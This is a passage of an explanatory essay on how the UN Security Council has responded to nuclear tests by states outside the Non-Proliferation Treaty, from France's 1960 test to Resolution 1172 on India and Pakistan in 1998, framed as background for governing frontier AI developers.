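# UN Security Council responses to nuclear testing outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and whether they could be applied to frontier AI developers

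## The Council's powers and the states the treaty does not bind

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and nearly every state belongs to it. A few states have built and tested nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Only the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body to which UN members have given primary responsibility for international peace and security, can place a legal duty on such a state against its will. The same powers would be the obvious ones to consider if some developers of the most capable AI systems stayed outside a future agreement on AI. The relevant law in both cases is in a small number of articles, most of them in the UN Charter.

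### The bargain and the states outside it

NPT members fall into two classes with different duties. The bargain between them is in the first six of the treaty's eleven articles, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device. In Article III it accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return it keeps its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with some claim on other members' help, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states may not transfer their weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state build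 its own. They may keep their existing weapons while disarmament talks continue, and they have done so for more than half a century.

The treaty reserves privileged status for nuclear-weapon states, which Article IX defines as those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), the United Kingdom, France and China. They are also the permanent members of the Security Council. A state that first tested after that date cannot qualify unless the treaty is amended, which would require the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

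The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists four states outside the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. Because of the 1967 date, these three could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean dismantling their weapons and putting their nuclear material under safeguards. South Africa took that route, joining on 10 July 1991 according to the membership list in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) States Parties* (2009). China joined on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August 1992, according to a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). So from 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's seat on the Council, until 1992, two of the five permanent members were outside the treaty.

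North Korea is missing from the count of four, presumably because states disagree about whether it has left the treaty. Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. The withdrawing state judges its own reasons, and the article gives the Council no power to refuse. North Korea threatened to withdraw in 1993 and announced that it had done so in 2003. In May 2026 its UN envoy, Kim Song, still complained that the United States and others questioned its status, and he repeated that the NPT would not bind his country "under any circumstances whatsoever" (The Straits Times, *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). When asked about North Korea's denuclearisation,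 China said that its position had not changed and that states must uphold the treaty's authority (Kim, 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*).

Iran, a party to the treaty since 1970, may become the next test of Article X. In September 2026, 130 of its lawmakers invoked the article and asked parliament to start the legal process of leaving, arguing that accepting inspections had not protected Iran's nuclear sites from attack, according to the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* reported in late November that, according to foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei, nobody had notified the ministry of a decision to withdraw and Iran was still meeting its obligations. Mehr News' *Iran not to drop its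 conditions under pressure, threats* reported that he gave the right to peaceful nuclear energy as one reason for membership, which is roughly how the treaty's drafters intended the bargain to work.

A state that never joined the NPT does not need to withdraw under Article X. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, and the NPT accordingly places its duties on each "State Party". The treaty does affect outsiders indirectly, through their suppliers. Under Article III, no party may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state, member or not, unless safeguards cover the material. That can make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, but it does not make the programme unlawful for the state that runs it.

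The treaty's parties also struggle to take a strong collective position. The treaty provides for a conference to review its operation every five years, where by custom the parties seek a final document that all of them accept. In May 2026 they failed to agree on one for the third conference in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to one sentence about Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran would not accept.

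### How the Council votes and what it can order

Five of the Council's fifteen members sit permanently and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two years. Each has one vote. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter a procedural decision needs nine votes in favour, and any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Those words are the source of the veto. A single vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States defeats a draft that the other fourteen support. An abstention does not, whatever "concurring" might suggest. In its repertory of practice on Article 27 the United Nations lists cases in which permanent members abstained, and the Council has long treated resolutions passed in this way as valid. (Until August 1965 the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, so the earliest nuclear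 tests fell under those rules.)

The one exception to the right to vote is that a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions about the peaceful settlement of that dispute. This duty does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter under which the Council can order sanctions or authorise force. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself or any state it wishes to protect.

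The Council differs from a treaty conference because of Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which members agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The Council's authority also rests on consent, but states gave that consent once, when they joined the UN, and it covers decisions that nobody had yet thought of. India, Pakistan, Israel, South Sudan and North Korea are all UN members, so a Council decision about nuclear weapons can bind them whether or not they are parties to the NPT.

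The stronger powers begin with Article 39. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter has no definition of a threat to the peace, and the Council does not have to find that anyone has broken a rule. This matters a good deal for states outside the NPT, because a perfectly lawful test can still be a threat. Once the Council has made the finding, it can use either of two articles:

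- Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. The Charter's examples are the complete or partial interruption of economic relations, of transport and of communications, and the breaking of diplomatic relations. The list is open. In modern practice it includes targeted sanctions, such as asset freezes and travel bans on named people and firms, and sectoral sanctions, which ban or cap whole branches of trade.
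- Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces, including blockade. The Council may turn to it if it considers that measures under Article 41 have proved inadequate or would be. It does not have to try sanctions first.

Two further Charter provisions rule out objections that states might raise. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a state that tests a weapon on its own soil cannot block such measures by calling the test a domestic matter. Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. If the Council bans imports of coal from some country, a member cannot cite a trade treaty with that country as a reason to keep buying.

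The Charter does not give the Council general power to legislate on weapons. Article 26 makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but it must submit these to the UN's members, who may reject them. To issue a binding order, the Council has to use its powers over particular threats, or stretch those powers to cover a general threat.

### The steps from silence to force

In practice the Council has six responses to a nuclear test, from the weakest to the strongest.

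| Response | What it takes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No member raises the test, or too few want to act | None |
| Press statement | All fifteen members agree on a text for the media | None |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen agree on a text, which the president reads out at a formal meeting | Goes on the Council's record; in general creates no duty |
| Resolution outside Chapter VII | Nine votes and no veto | Depends on the wording and circumstances |
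| Sanctions under Article 41 | A finding under Article 39, nine votes and no veto | Members must carry them out |
| Force under Article 42 | The same, and a judgment that sanctions are inadequate | Makes lawful a use of force that the Charter would otherwise forbid |

The stronger responses are not always harder to adopt. The two kinds of statement need the agreement of every member, so any one of the ten elected members can block them, although none can veto a resolution. If one elected member objects, the Council might find it easier to adopt a resolution than to issue a mild statement. Disagreement among the permanent members can block everything in the table except silence, though it cannot so easily stop a discussion, because the decision to hold one is procedural and not subject to the veto.

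### When a resolution binds

Most of the legal argument concerns the fourth row of the table. Each numbered paragraph of a Council resolution opens with a verb, and members often spend their time negotiating which one to use. "Decides" is the clearest sign that a paragraph is binding, because Article 25 requires states to comply with the Council's "decisions" and Article 41 also refers to what the Council may "decide". The Charter does not use "demands" to describe the Council's powers, so although the word sounds at least as stern, its legal effect has to come from elsewhere in the resolution. "Calls upon" usually reads as an appeal, but the Charter uses it both for asking states to settle a dispute peacefully (Article 33) and for having members apply sanctions (Article 41), which suggests that the verb alone cannot determine whether a paragraph is binding.

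The International Court of Justice reached much the same conclusion in the leading authority, *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). The UN had ended South Africa's mandate to govern Namibia, but South Africa refused to leave. In Resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and, in a paragraph beginning "Calls upon", told all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that declaration. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

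The Court rejected the objection that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, finding no support for it in the Charter. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without limitation and stands outside Chapter VII. It would also be superfluous if it covered only enforcement, since Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding. The second objection was that the Council's wording urged action rather than required it. The Court answered that whether the Council has used its power to bind depends in each case on the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help to show the legal consequences.

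The judges gave weight to an earlier resolution in the same series, in which the Council had recalled members' obligations under Article 25. They concluded that the "calls upon" paragraph bound all UN members, including any that had voted against it. The judges voted 11 to 4 on what other states had to do.

An advisory opinion is not binding, and a test that looks at all the circumstances leaves considerable room for disagreement. A government that receives a "demand" can usually find something in the debate to support reading it as only a request. When the Council wants to leave no doubt that a measure is binding, it says that it is acting under Chapter VII and writes "decides", as it did against North Korea in Resolution 1718 of 2006. In Resolution 1172 of 1998, on India and Pakistan, it made demands without invoking Chapter VII, so their legal force is easier to dispute.

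### Why a test is not in itself a breach

No article of the NPT bans nuclear explosions as such. If a non-nuclear-weapon state inside the treaty set one off, it would be in breach of Article II, because it must have made or acquired the device. The treaty places no corresponding ban on nuclear-weapon states, and Article V even provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. A state outside the treaty does not breach it by testing. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, cited in the NPT's preamble, bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

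The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would close that gap for its parties. The UN General Assembly approved it in September 1996, and it bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, whether for weapons or peaceful purposes. More than 90% of the 337 facilities planned for its monitoring network are already running, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), an explainer from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty, which 188 states have signed, according to *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026).

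But the CTBT is not in force. It cannot take effect until all 44 named states with nuclear weapons or the potential to make them have ratified it, and only 35 have. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. Five of them (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States) signed the treaty but never ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

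Signing the CTBT without ratifying it may still carry a weaker duty. Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reported that in November 2026 Reza Najafi, Iran's envoy to the test-ban organisation, argued that President Trump's talk of resuming tests violated the American commitment not to undermine the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force. Iran is not a neutral party, since its own nuclear sites have been attacked, but the principle is an ordinary one in treaty law. It does not bind India, Pakistan or North Korea, the only states to have tested openly since the CTBT opened for signature, because none of them has signed it.

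For these three states, a Council resolution can create an obligation not to test even if no treaty does. The first test by such a state may break no treaty. If the Council responds with a binding decision prohibiting further tests, a second test breaches Article 25 of the Charter. The decision binds the state even if it never joined the NPT or has left it. A party can leave the NPT on three months' notice, but the Charter has no withdrawal clause.

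## 1960 to 1991: tests without a response, and resolutions on South Africa and Israel

France, China and India tested their first nuclear devices between 1960 and 1974, and the Security Council passed no resolution about any of them. A binding decision after a first test could have made a second one unlawful, but the Council issued no such decision during the Cold War. Two of its resolutions did address nuclear programmes outside the NPT, South Africa's in 1977 and Israel's in 1981, but the Council was considering South Africa because of apartheid and Israel because of its air raid on Iraq. The Council first described the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to peace in a presidential statement in January 1992.

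### France and China

France exploded its first bomb, code-named Gerboise Bleue, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. The NPT did not yet exist, and France had a veto as a permanent member of the Council. African and Asian states had already taken their objections to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 20 November 1959 the Assembly asked France to refrain from the tests, by 51 votes to 16 with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Question of French nuclear tests in the Sahara*, 1959). The resolution was only a recommendation and did not bind France.

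Britain had tried to weaken even that by putting forward a rival draft in committee with Italy and Peru. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1052nd meeting* (1959), one delegate complained that this draft accepted France's right to test until France joined some future agreement. In Hansard (1959), the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, said Britain had opposed the African and Asian draft because it wrongly assumed the tests would endanger health in other countries. But according to Chloë Mayoux, Britain wanted to stay on good terms with both France and Nigeria, which was about to become independent, so it produced technical arguments that tests in the Sahara would be safe, without knowing exactly what France planned. Fallout from Gerboise Bleue reached Nigeria that same February.

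After the test, some states asked for a special session of the Assembly, but by mid-April they had not won over a majority of members, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Request for the summoning of a special session of the General Assembly* (1960). *Resolutions passed by the United Nations Security Council in 1960* lists nothing on the French tests for the first half of the year, though it lists resolutions on new members and on the case of Adolf Eichmann. On 1 April, the day of France's second explosion, the Council adopted a resolution on South Africa. France's veto would have defeated a resolution against it but could not have prevented a debate, so its critics presumably thought a debate in the Council would gain them little.

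France did not join the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, and in 1966 it moved its testing to the Pacific. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. New Zealand's *Request for the indication of Interim Measures of Protection* argued that the region's isolated island peoples could at least expect an unpolluted environment. New Zealand also argued that France had undertaken, in an older treaty on settling disputes, not to aggravate the dispute. The Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries. France tested again that summer, then announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground, and the Court found that nothing was left to decide. The case probably added to the pressure on France, but it concerned fallout, and France kept its weapons and continued to test them.

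When China first tested a nuclear weapon, on 16 October 1964, the government in Taiwan held China's seat and veto on the Council, and the People's Republic, which had carried out the test, had no seat in the UN. A Council demand would have gone to a government that the UN did not accept as China's. The Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) called self-defence the right of every sovereign state and presented the bomb as an answer to American nuclear threats. US President Johnson (1964), in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, said that the test came as no surprise and warned against overestimating its military significance.

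Diplomacy followed, mostly outside the Council. Beijing proposed a world summit on nuclear disarmament, and UN Secretary-General U Thant suggested a meeting, perhaps the next year. Time's *Red China Start of the Chain* reported that the State Department had already dismissed the idea as "a sucker proposal" because it did not mention inspection. The United States replied that China could always sign the partial test ban. China tested again in May 1965, and again the Council adopted no resolution.

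The Council eventually responded to the wider problem by offering protection to states that joined the NPT. India had asked for security guarantees after the Chinese test, and in June 1968 the Council adopted Resolution 255, which welcomed promises by some nuclear powers to help any non-nuclear party to the treaty that came under nuclear attack. The resolution made no demands of states that stayed outside the treaty. Ten members voted for it and five abstained, including France, India and Pakistan. France did not join the treaty for decades, and India and Pakistan still have not joined.

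### India's explosion of May 1974

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The NPT had then been in force for four years. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1974* lists 52 meetings for the year, none of them about India's test. The Council next met ten days after the explosion, to discuss fighting on the Iraq-Iran border. From July it spent much of its time on Cyprus, after a coup and a Turkish invasion divided the island.

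The legal case against India would have been weak. India was not a party to the NPT, and the 1963 test ban, which it had joined, did not cover underground explosions. Any UN member could still have brought the test to the Council as a danger to peace, but the Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty of friendship with India in 1971, would probably have vetoed anything severe. The General Assembly did not condemn the test either. That December it adopted two competing resolutions on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, one from Pakistan and one from India.

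The countries that had sold India its technology reacted more strongly. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes and maintained that it had done so because the explosion was peaceful, but Canada did not accept that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, after talks on tighter conditions failed. India had to finish a half-built Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan by itself.

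If one supplier set strict conditions alone, the customer could buy from a competitor. In 1975 seven exporters (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London to agree common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, required buyers to accept safeguards on their imports and to promise not to use the imports for any nuclear explosion. Members also agreed to be careful about selling plants for uranium enrichment and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, because both can make bomb material.

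The group needed no Council vote, and it could include France, which was outside the NPT but had as much reason as anyone to fear losing sales to less careful competitors. But its rules were political promises that no court could enforce. Until 1992 they also allowed sales to countries that had safeguards on the imported equipment but kept other plants closed to inspectors, as Israel, Pakistan and South Africa did.

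### The embargo on South Africa

The Council first used its binding powers on a nuclear programme outside the treaty in November 1977. In August the Soviet Union had detected what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American intelligence soon confirmed it. In October South Africa's government cracked down on opponents of apartheid and on the press. At the end of the month France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed drafts with wider sanctions. They would accept only an arms embargo, which the Council adopted unanimously on 4 November.

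The UN Security Council's *Resolution 418 (1977)* is worded as binding. The Council states that it is acting under Chapter VII, "determines" that a threat to the peace exists, and "decides" what states must do. The resolution imposed the Council's first mandatory sanctions on a UN member. Its preamble expresses grave concern that South Africa is close to producing nuclear weapons, but the finding covers a broader threat, "the acquisition by South Africa of arms and related matériel", in light of the government's policies and acts.

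The Council ordered all states to stop supplying South Africa with arms, spare parts and the means of making them, and not to help it develop or build nuclear weapons. Both orders were addressed to suppliers. The Council did not tell South Africa to stop its programme, open its plants to inspectors or join the NPT. It also did not forbid civilian nuclear trade, and France went on building two power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town.

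A month later the Council set up a committee of all its members to oversee the embargo. The committee was not very active in its first two years. It investigated seven alleged violations, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council, 16 June 1979-15 June 1980* (1980). In September 1982, at the UN Security Council's *2398th meeting* (1982), members were still discussing the committee's ideas for making the embargo more effective. Meanwhile, South Africa built up a large arms industry with help from abroad.

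Compliance with the nuclear clause is harder to judge, because cooperation on weapons would have been secret. Suspicion has centred on Israel. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, describe technical exchanges between South Africa and Israel going back to the 1960s, when South Africa supplied Israel with a little natural uranium, but say that hard evidence of joint weapons work is scarce. In any case, the clause did not stop South Africa from making its own highly enriched uranium and completing six weapons while the embargo was in force.

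### The flash of September 1979

At 00:52 GMT on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces two pulses of light because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, then thins enough for the light to pass. *Double Flash* (Krzyzaniak, 2019) reports that Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all from known nuclear tests. President Carter wrote in his diary that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

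American officials have never fully agreed on what the satellite detected. A panel of scientists working for the CIA found in October that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House then appointed its own eight-member panel, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to consider only technical questions. The satellite's two sensors had recorded different strengths for the second pulse (Wright and De Geer, 2017, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*). Largely for that reason, Ruina's panel thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and that the debris had reflected sunlight.

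Other evidence has pointed towards a test. The US Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sound to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Jack Varona, a Defense Intelligence Agency official, called the panel's report a "whitewash". *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) adds that Australian sheep had radioactive iodine in their thyroids, consistent with grazing under a plume from a small test on that date. In February 1980, Carter wrote of a growing belief among his scientists that Israel had tested a bomb.

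The evidence is still incomplete. Aircraft found no fallout, a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater proved false, and the naval laboratory's study remains secret. In *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr brought former officials together in 2019 and found them still divided. John Deutch, under secretary of energy at the time, still believed there had been no test. John Despres, then the CIA's senior officer on proliferation, had leaned towards an Israeli test with South African logistical help. On balance, a small nuclear test is the more likely explanation, with Israel the most likely tester, but this is an inference, and nobody has produced a confession or a sample of debris.

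The United States had reasons not to find out whether Israel or South Africa had carried out a test. Both had joined the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, so a test by either would have broken a treaty, unlike India's test in 1974. Burr and Cohen point out that Carter had overseen the signing of the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel only six months earlier, and that American law would have called for sanctions on Israel. Despres told the 2019 meeting that nobody needed to put pressure on the scientists. The intelligence could not meet the standard of proof for taking action, which suited the government.

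The Security Council met on 21 September, the day before the flash, to condemn South Africa's declaration of independence for Venda, one of its black "homelands". It took no action in the following week, according to the *Summary statement by the Secretary-General* (1979). News of the flash leaked in late October. On 26 October, Komatina, Acting President of the UN Council for Namibia, sent the Secretary-General a statement that presented a South African explosion as fact, and asked him to circulate it to the Security Council (*Letter dated 26 October 1979 from the Acting President*, 1979). On the same day, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate.

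The UN Secretary-General investigated by writing to governments. His *Inquiry into the reports concerning a nuclear explosion by South Africa* (1979) contains two replies. South Africa denied all knowledge and enclosed a statement from its Atomic Energy Board, which had found no fresh fission products in samples up to 22 October. The board argued that winds would have carried debris around the hemisphere in about 21 days, as they had after the French tests. The United States replied that it had a single uncorroborated satellite signal, which experts were examining. It did not mention that a CIA panel had already found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion.

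The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1979* lists sixteen more Council meetings that year, none of them about the flash. Two, at the start of November, dealt with South African attacks on Angola. The Assembly did a little more in December, when it commissioned an expert report, *South Africa's Plan and Capability in the Nuclear Field*.

The embargo committee came closest to a Council response. On 31 October it set up a working group on how to keep nuclear weapons from South Africa, but its members disagreed, as it reported in the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 421 (1977)* (1979). Ten members, including China and the Soviet Union, wanted to prohibit all nuclear collaboration with South Africa. The other five, France, Norway, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States, refused. They argued that a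 total ban would make South Africa less likely to join the NPT and accept inspection, and several preferred to stop only the exports that could help a weapons programme. Norway suggested, as a compromise, that states end collaboration unless South Africa accepted safeguards on its entire nuclear programme.

Ten votes would have been enough to pass a resolution, but three of the five objectors could veto it. The five had a serious argument, since a country with no nuclear trade left to lose has less reason to let inspectors in, but it was also convenient for governments with South African contracts. France, which did not join the NPT until thirteen years later, was among those urging South Africa to join, or at least accepting that as the goal.

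### Osirak and Israel's undeclared weapons

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, and the Council took up the attack five days later. Israel, which was not a party to the NPT, said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs. Iraq had belonged to the NPT from the start. IAEA inspectors had inspected the site, and the agency's head told the Council that they had applied safeguards in Iraq satisfactorily.

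The Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* unanimously on 19 June, with the United States voting in favour. It strongly condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. It also said that the attack seriously threatened the whole system of safeguards and that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". In the fifth paragraph, the Council went beyond the raid and called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under the safeguards" of the IAEA. Israel had never joined the NPT, which requires its non-nuclear members to accept these inspections.

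The request had little legal force. The resolution does not refer to Chapter VII or Article 25, and its preamble describes the air attack as the danger to peace. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister, and it contains no sanctions. Even under the International Court's broad approach in the Namibia case, "calls upon" would be hard to read here as an order.

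Israel did not comply. Five years later, the UN General Assembly deplored its refusal in *Resolution 41/12* and repeated the call for safeguards. The reactor at Dimona, where Israel makes its plutonium, is still closed to the IAEA. Israel paid Iraq no compensation, and in 2007 it bombed a reactor in Syria.

Israel has never declared its nuclear weapons. Its governments have said for decades that they will not be the first to introduce such weapons to the Middle East, without saying what they mean by "introduce". In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs and details to a British newspaper. Outside estimates now put the arsenal at around 90 warheads. The Council passed no resolution in response to Vanunu's disclosures, and it has never passed one aimed at the arsenal itself. Its members had no obvious occasion to act because Israel had not acknowledged a test,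 and they had little hope of success because an American veto was likely.

Resolution 487 also had a weakness on Iraq's side. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq found a large secret weapons programme that safeguards had missed. The Council had already ordered Iraq, in April of that year and under Chapter VII, to give up any such programme. This order was far harsher than anything the Council had addressed to states outside the treaty, and Iraq was a treaty member that had just lost a war.

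### Why South Africa dismantled its bombs

South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided within months to end the programme. Engineers had taken the six bombs apart by the middle of 1991, and South Africa joined the NPT that July. De Klerk did not fully disclose the programme to parliament until March 1993.

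Sanctions seem like a natural explanation for South Africa's decision to give up its bombs. By the late 1980s the country was short of foreign loans, many of its trading partners had restricted trade, and the embargo made modern aircraft hard to obtain. De Klerk said that the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. On 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the treaty, President Bush lifted the main American economic sanctions.

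The details fit less well. Congress's conditions for lifting those sanctions concerned political prisoners, banned parties and racial laws, not nuclear weapons. The Council's embargo was in force throughout the time South Africa built its six bombs. It may even have encouraged the programme, since de Klerk cited his country's isolation, and the lack of anyone to call on for help if attacked, as reasons for building a deterrent. South Africa could also hardly trade away bombs it had not admitted to having. The Council lifted the embargo in May 1994, after the first democratic election, when the bombs had been gone for almost three years.

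De Klerk gave more weight to the end of the military threat. South Africa had been fighting in Angola against Angolan and Cuban forces that had Soviet weapons and advisers. In December 1988 the three countries signed agreements under which Cuba would withdraw some 50,000 troops and Namibia would become independent. The Berlin Wall fell the following November, at about the time de Klerk made his decision. The timing makes his explanation persuasive, but the change of president may also have mattered. De Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, stayed in office for eight months after the Angolan agreements without giving up the bombs.

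The approaching end of white rule may account for the speed and secrecy of South Africa's disarmament. De Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress on 2 February 1990, released Nelson Mandela on 11 February, and ordered the weapons dismantled in writing on 26 February. Officials also destroyed the design documents, which suggests they were worried about who would inherit them. A government with that motive would have had good reason to hide it, so the evidence is circumstantial and will probably remain so.

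These explanations are compatible. The settlement in Angola removed the main purpose of the bombs, and the coming transfer of power gave de Klerk a reason to act quickly. Sanctions contributed mostly by helping to bring about that transfer, and the most damaging ones came from banks and national governments. Resolution 418 may have made the programme slower and more expensive, but there is little sign that it led South Africa to end the programme.

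## 1998: the condemnation of India and Pakistan, and what became of its demands

The Security Council first met at the level of heads of state and government on 31 January 1992. By then the Cold War had ended, South Africa had dismantled its nuclear bombs, and a coalition acting with the Council's authority had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. John Major, the British prime minister, held the presidency and read out a statement on behalf of all fifteen members that called the spread of weapons of mass destruction "a threat to international peace and security". That is close to the wording of Article 39 of the UN Charter, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace.

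John Major told reporters that the polite language of the Council's 1992 presidential statement had a cutting edge, because it made proliferation the Council's business, with scope for action, according to the John Major Archive's transcript, *Mr Major's Joint Press Conference with UN Secretary General* (1992). It is less clear how much scope the statement gave. Presidential statements do not generally bind anyone, and this one concerned the spread of weapons in general, not any country's programme. Its most specific promise on nuclear weapons, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), was to take "appropriate measures" over violations that the IAEA reported. India, Pakistan and Israel had accepted safeguards on only some of their plants, so they had few rules to violate.

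India held an elected seat on the Council that year. When a reporter said that India's prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, had openly disagreed with the passage on nuclear weapons, Major replied that Rao had agreed to the whole statement and had only wanted to add to it. Six years later, the Council cited the statement in its resolution condemning the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests.

### From Pokhran to Resolution 1172

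On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices at Pokhran, the site of its 1974 test. Less than two months earlier, a coalition had taken office led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted India to have the bomb openly. The day after the tests, the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to President Clinton and other leaders that India's security was deteriorating, and alluded to China and Pakistan. Many analysts gave more weight to domestic politics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. Vajpayee's thirteen-party coalition was weak, and the tests were very popular.

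The Clinton administration told India that it could still avoid sanctions if it gave up further testing and deployment. India set off two more devices on 13 May and announced that its series was complete. Clinton imposed sanctions the same day. On 14 May the Council issued a presidential statement that strongly deplored the tests and urged India not to conduct any more. India was no longer a Council member, so it could not block the statement.

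For the next two weeks governments tried to stop Pakistan from testing as well. Clinton sent a team led by Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott to Islamabad. What Talbott could offer is unclear, though press speculation centred on F-16 fighters whose delivery the United States had blocked since 1990. On 28 May Pakistan announced that it had carried out five tests, and its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, said the country had settled the account with India. The Council deplored Pakistan's tests on 29 May in much the same words it had used about India's, and Pakistan tested again on 30 May.

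The foreign ministers of the five permanent members met in Geneva on 4 June. In a joint communiqué they condemned the tests, called on both countries to join the CTBT, the test-ban treaty of 1996, immediately and unconditionally, and asked them not to deploy nuclear weapons or missiles. They also offered to encourage talks on the causes of the conflict, including Kashmir, which both countries claim. The communiqué mattered in the Security Council because all five holders of a veto had already accepted its demands.

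Japan and Sweden had started work on a resolution, and Costa Rica and Slovenia joined them as sponsors. According to IPS's *India, Pakistan Make Strange Bedfellows* (1998), Indian and Pakistani diplomats lobbied on the same side through the Non-Aligned Movement and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, and Bahrain, Gabon, Gambia and Kenya declined to co-sponsor the text.

The draft became milder during the negotiations. In an early version, the Council was ready to "consider further measures" if the two countries did too little, but in the final text it was ready only to "consider further how best to ensure the implementation" of the resolution. China reportedly objected to a passage that encouraged states to stop supplying technology for the two weapons programmes. The final text kept the passage in looser language, encouraging states to prevent exports. The Council adopted Resolution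 1172 unanimously on 6 June, 26 days after India's first explosion.

### What the Council demanded and what it only encouraged

The operative paragraphs of *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* differ a good deal in strength.

| Verb | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns | India and Pakistan | The tests of May 1998 |
| Demands | India and Pakistan | No further nuclear tests |
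| Calls upon | India and Pakistan | Stop nuclear weapons programmes immediately; do not weaponise or deploy; stop developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; stop producing fissile material for weapons; confirm policies against exporting weapons technology |
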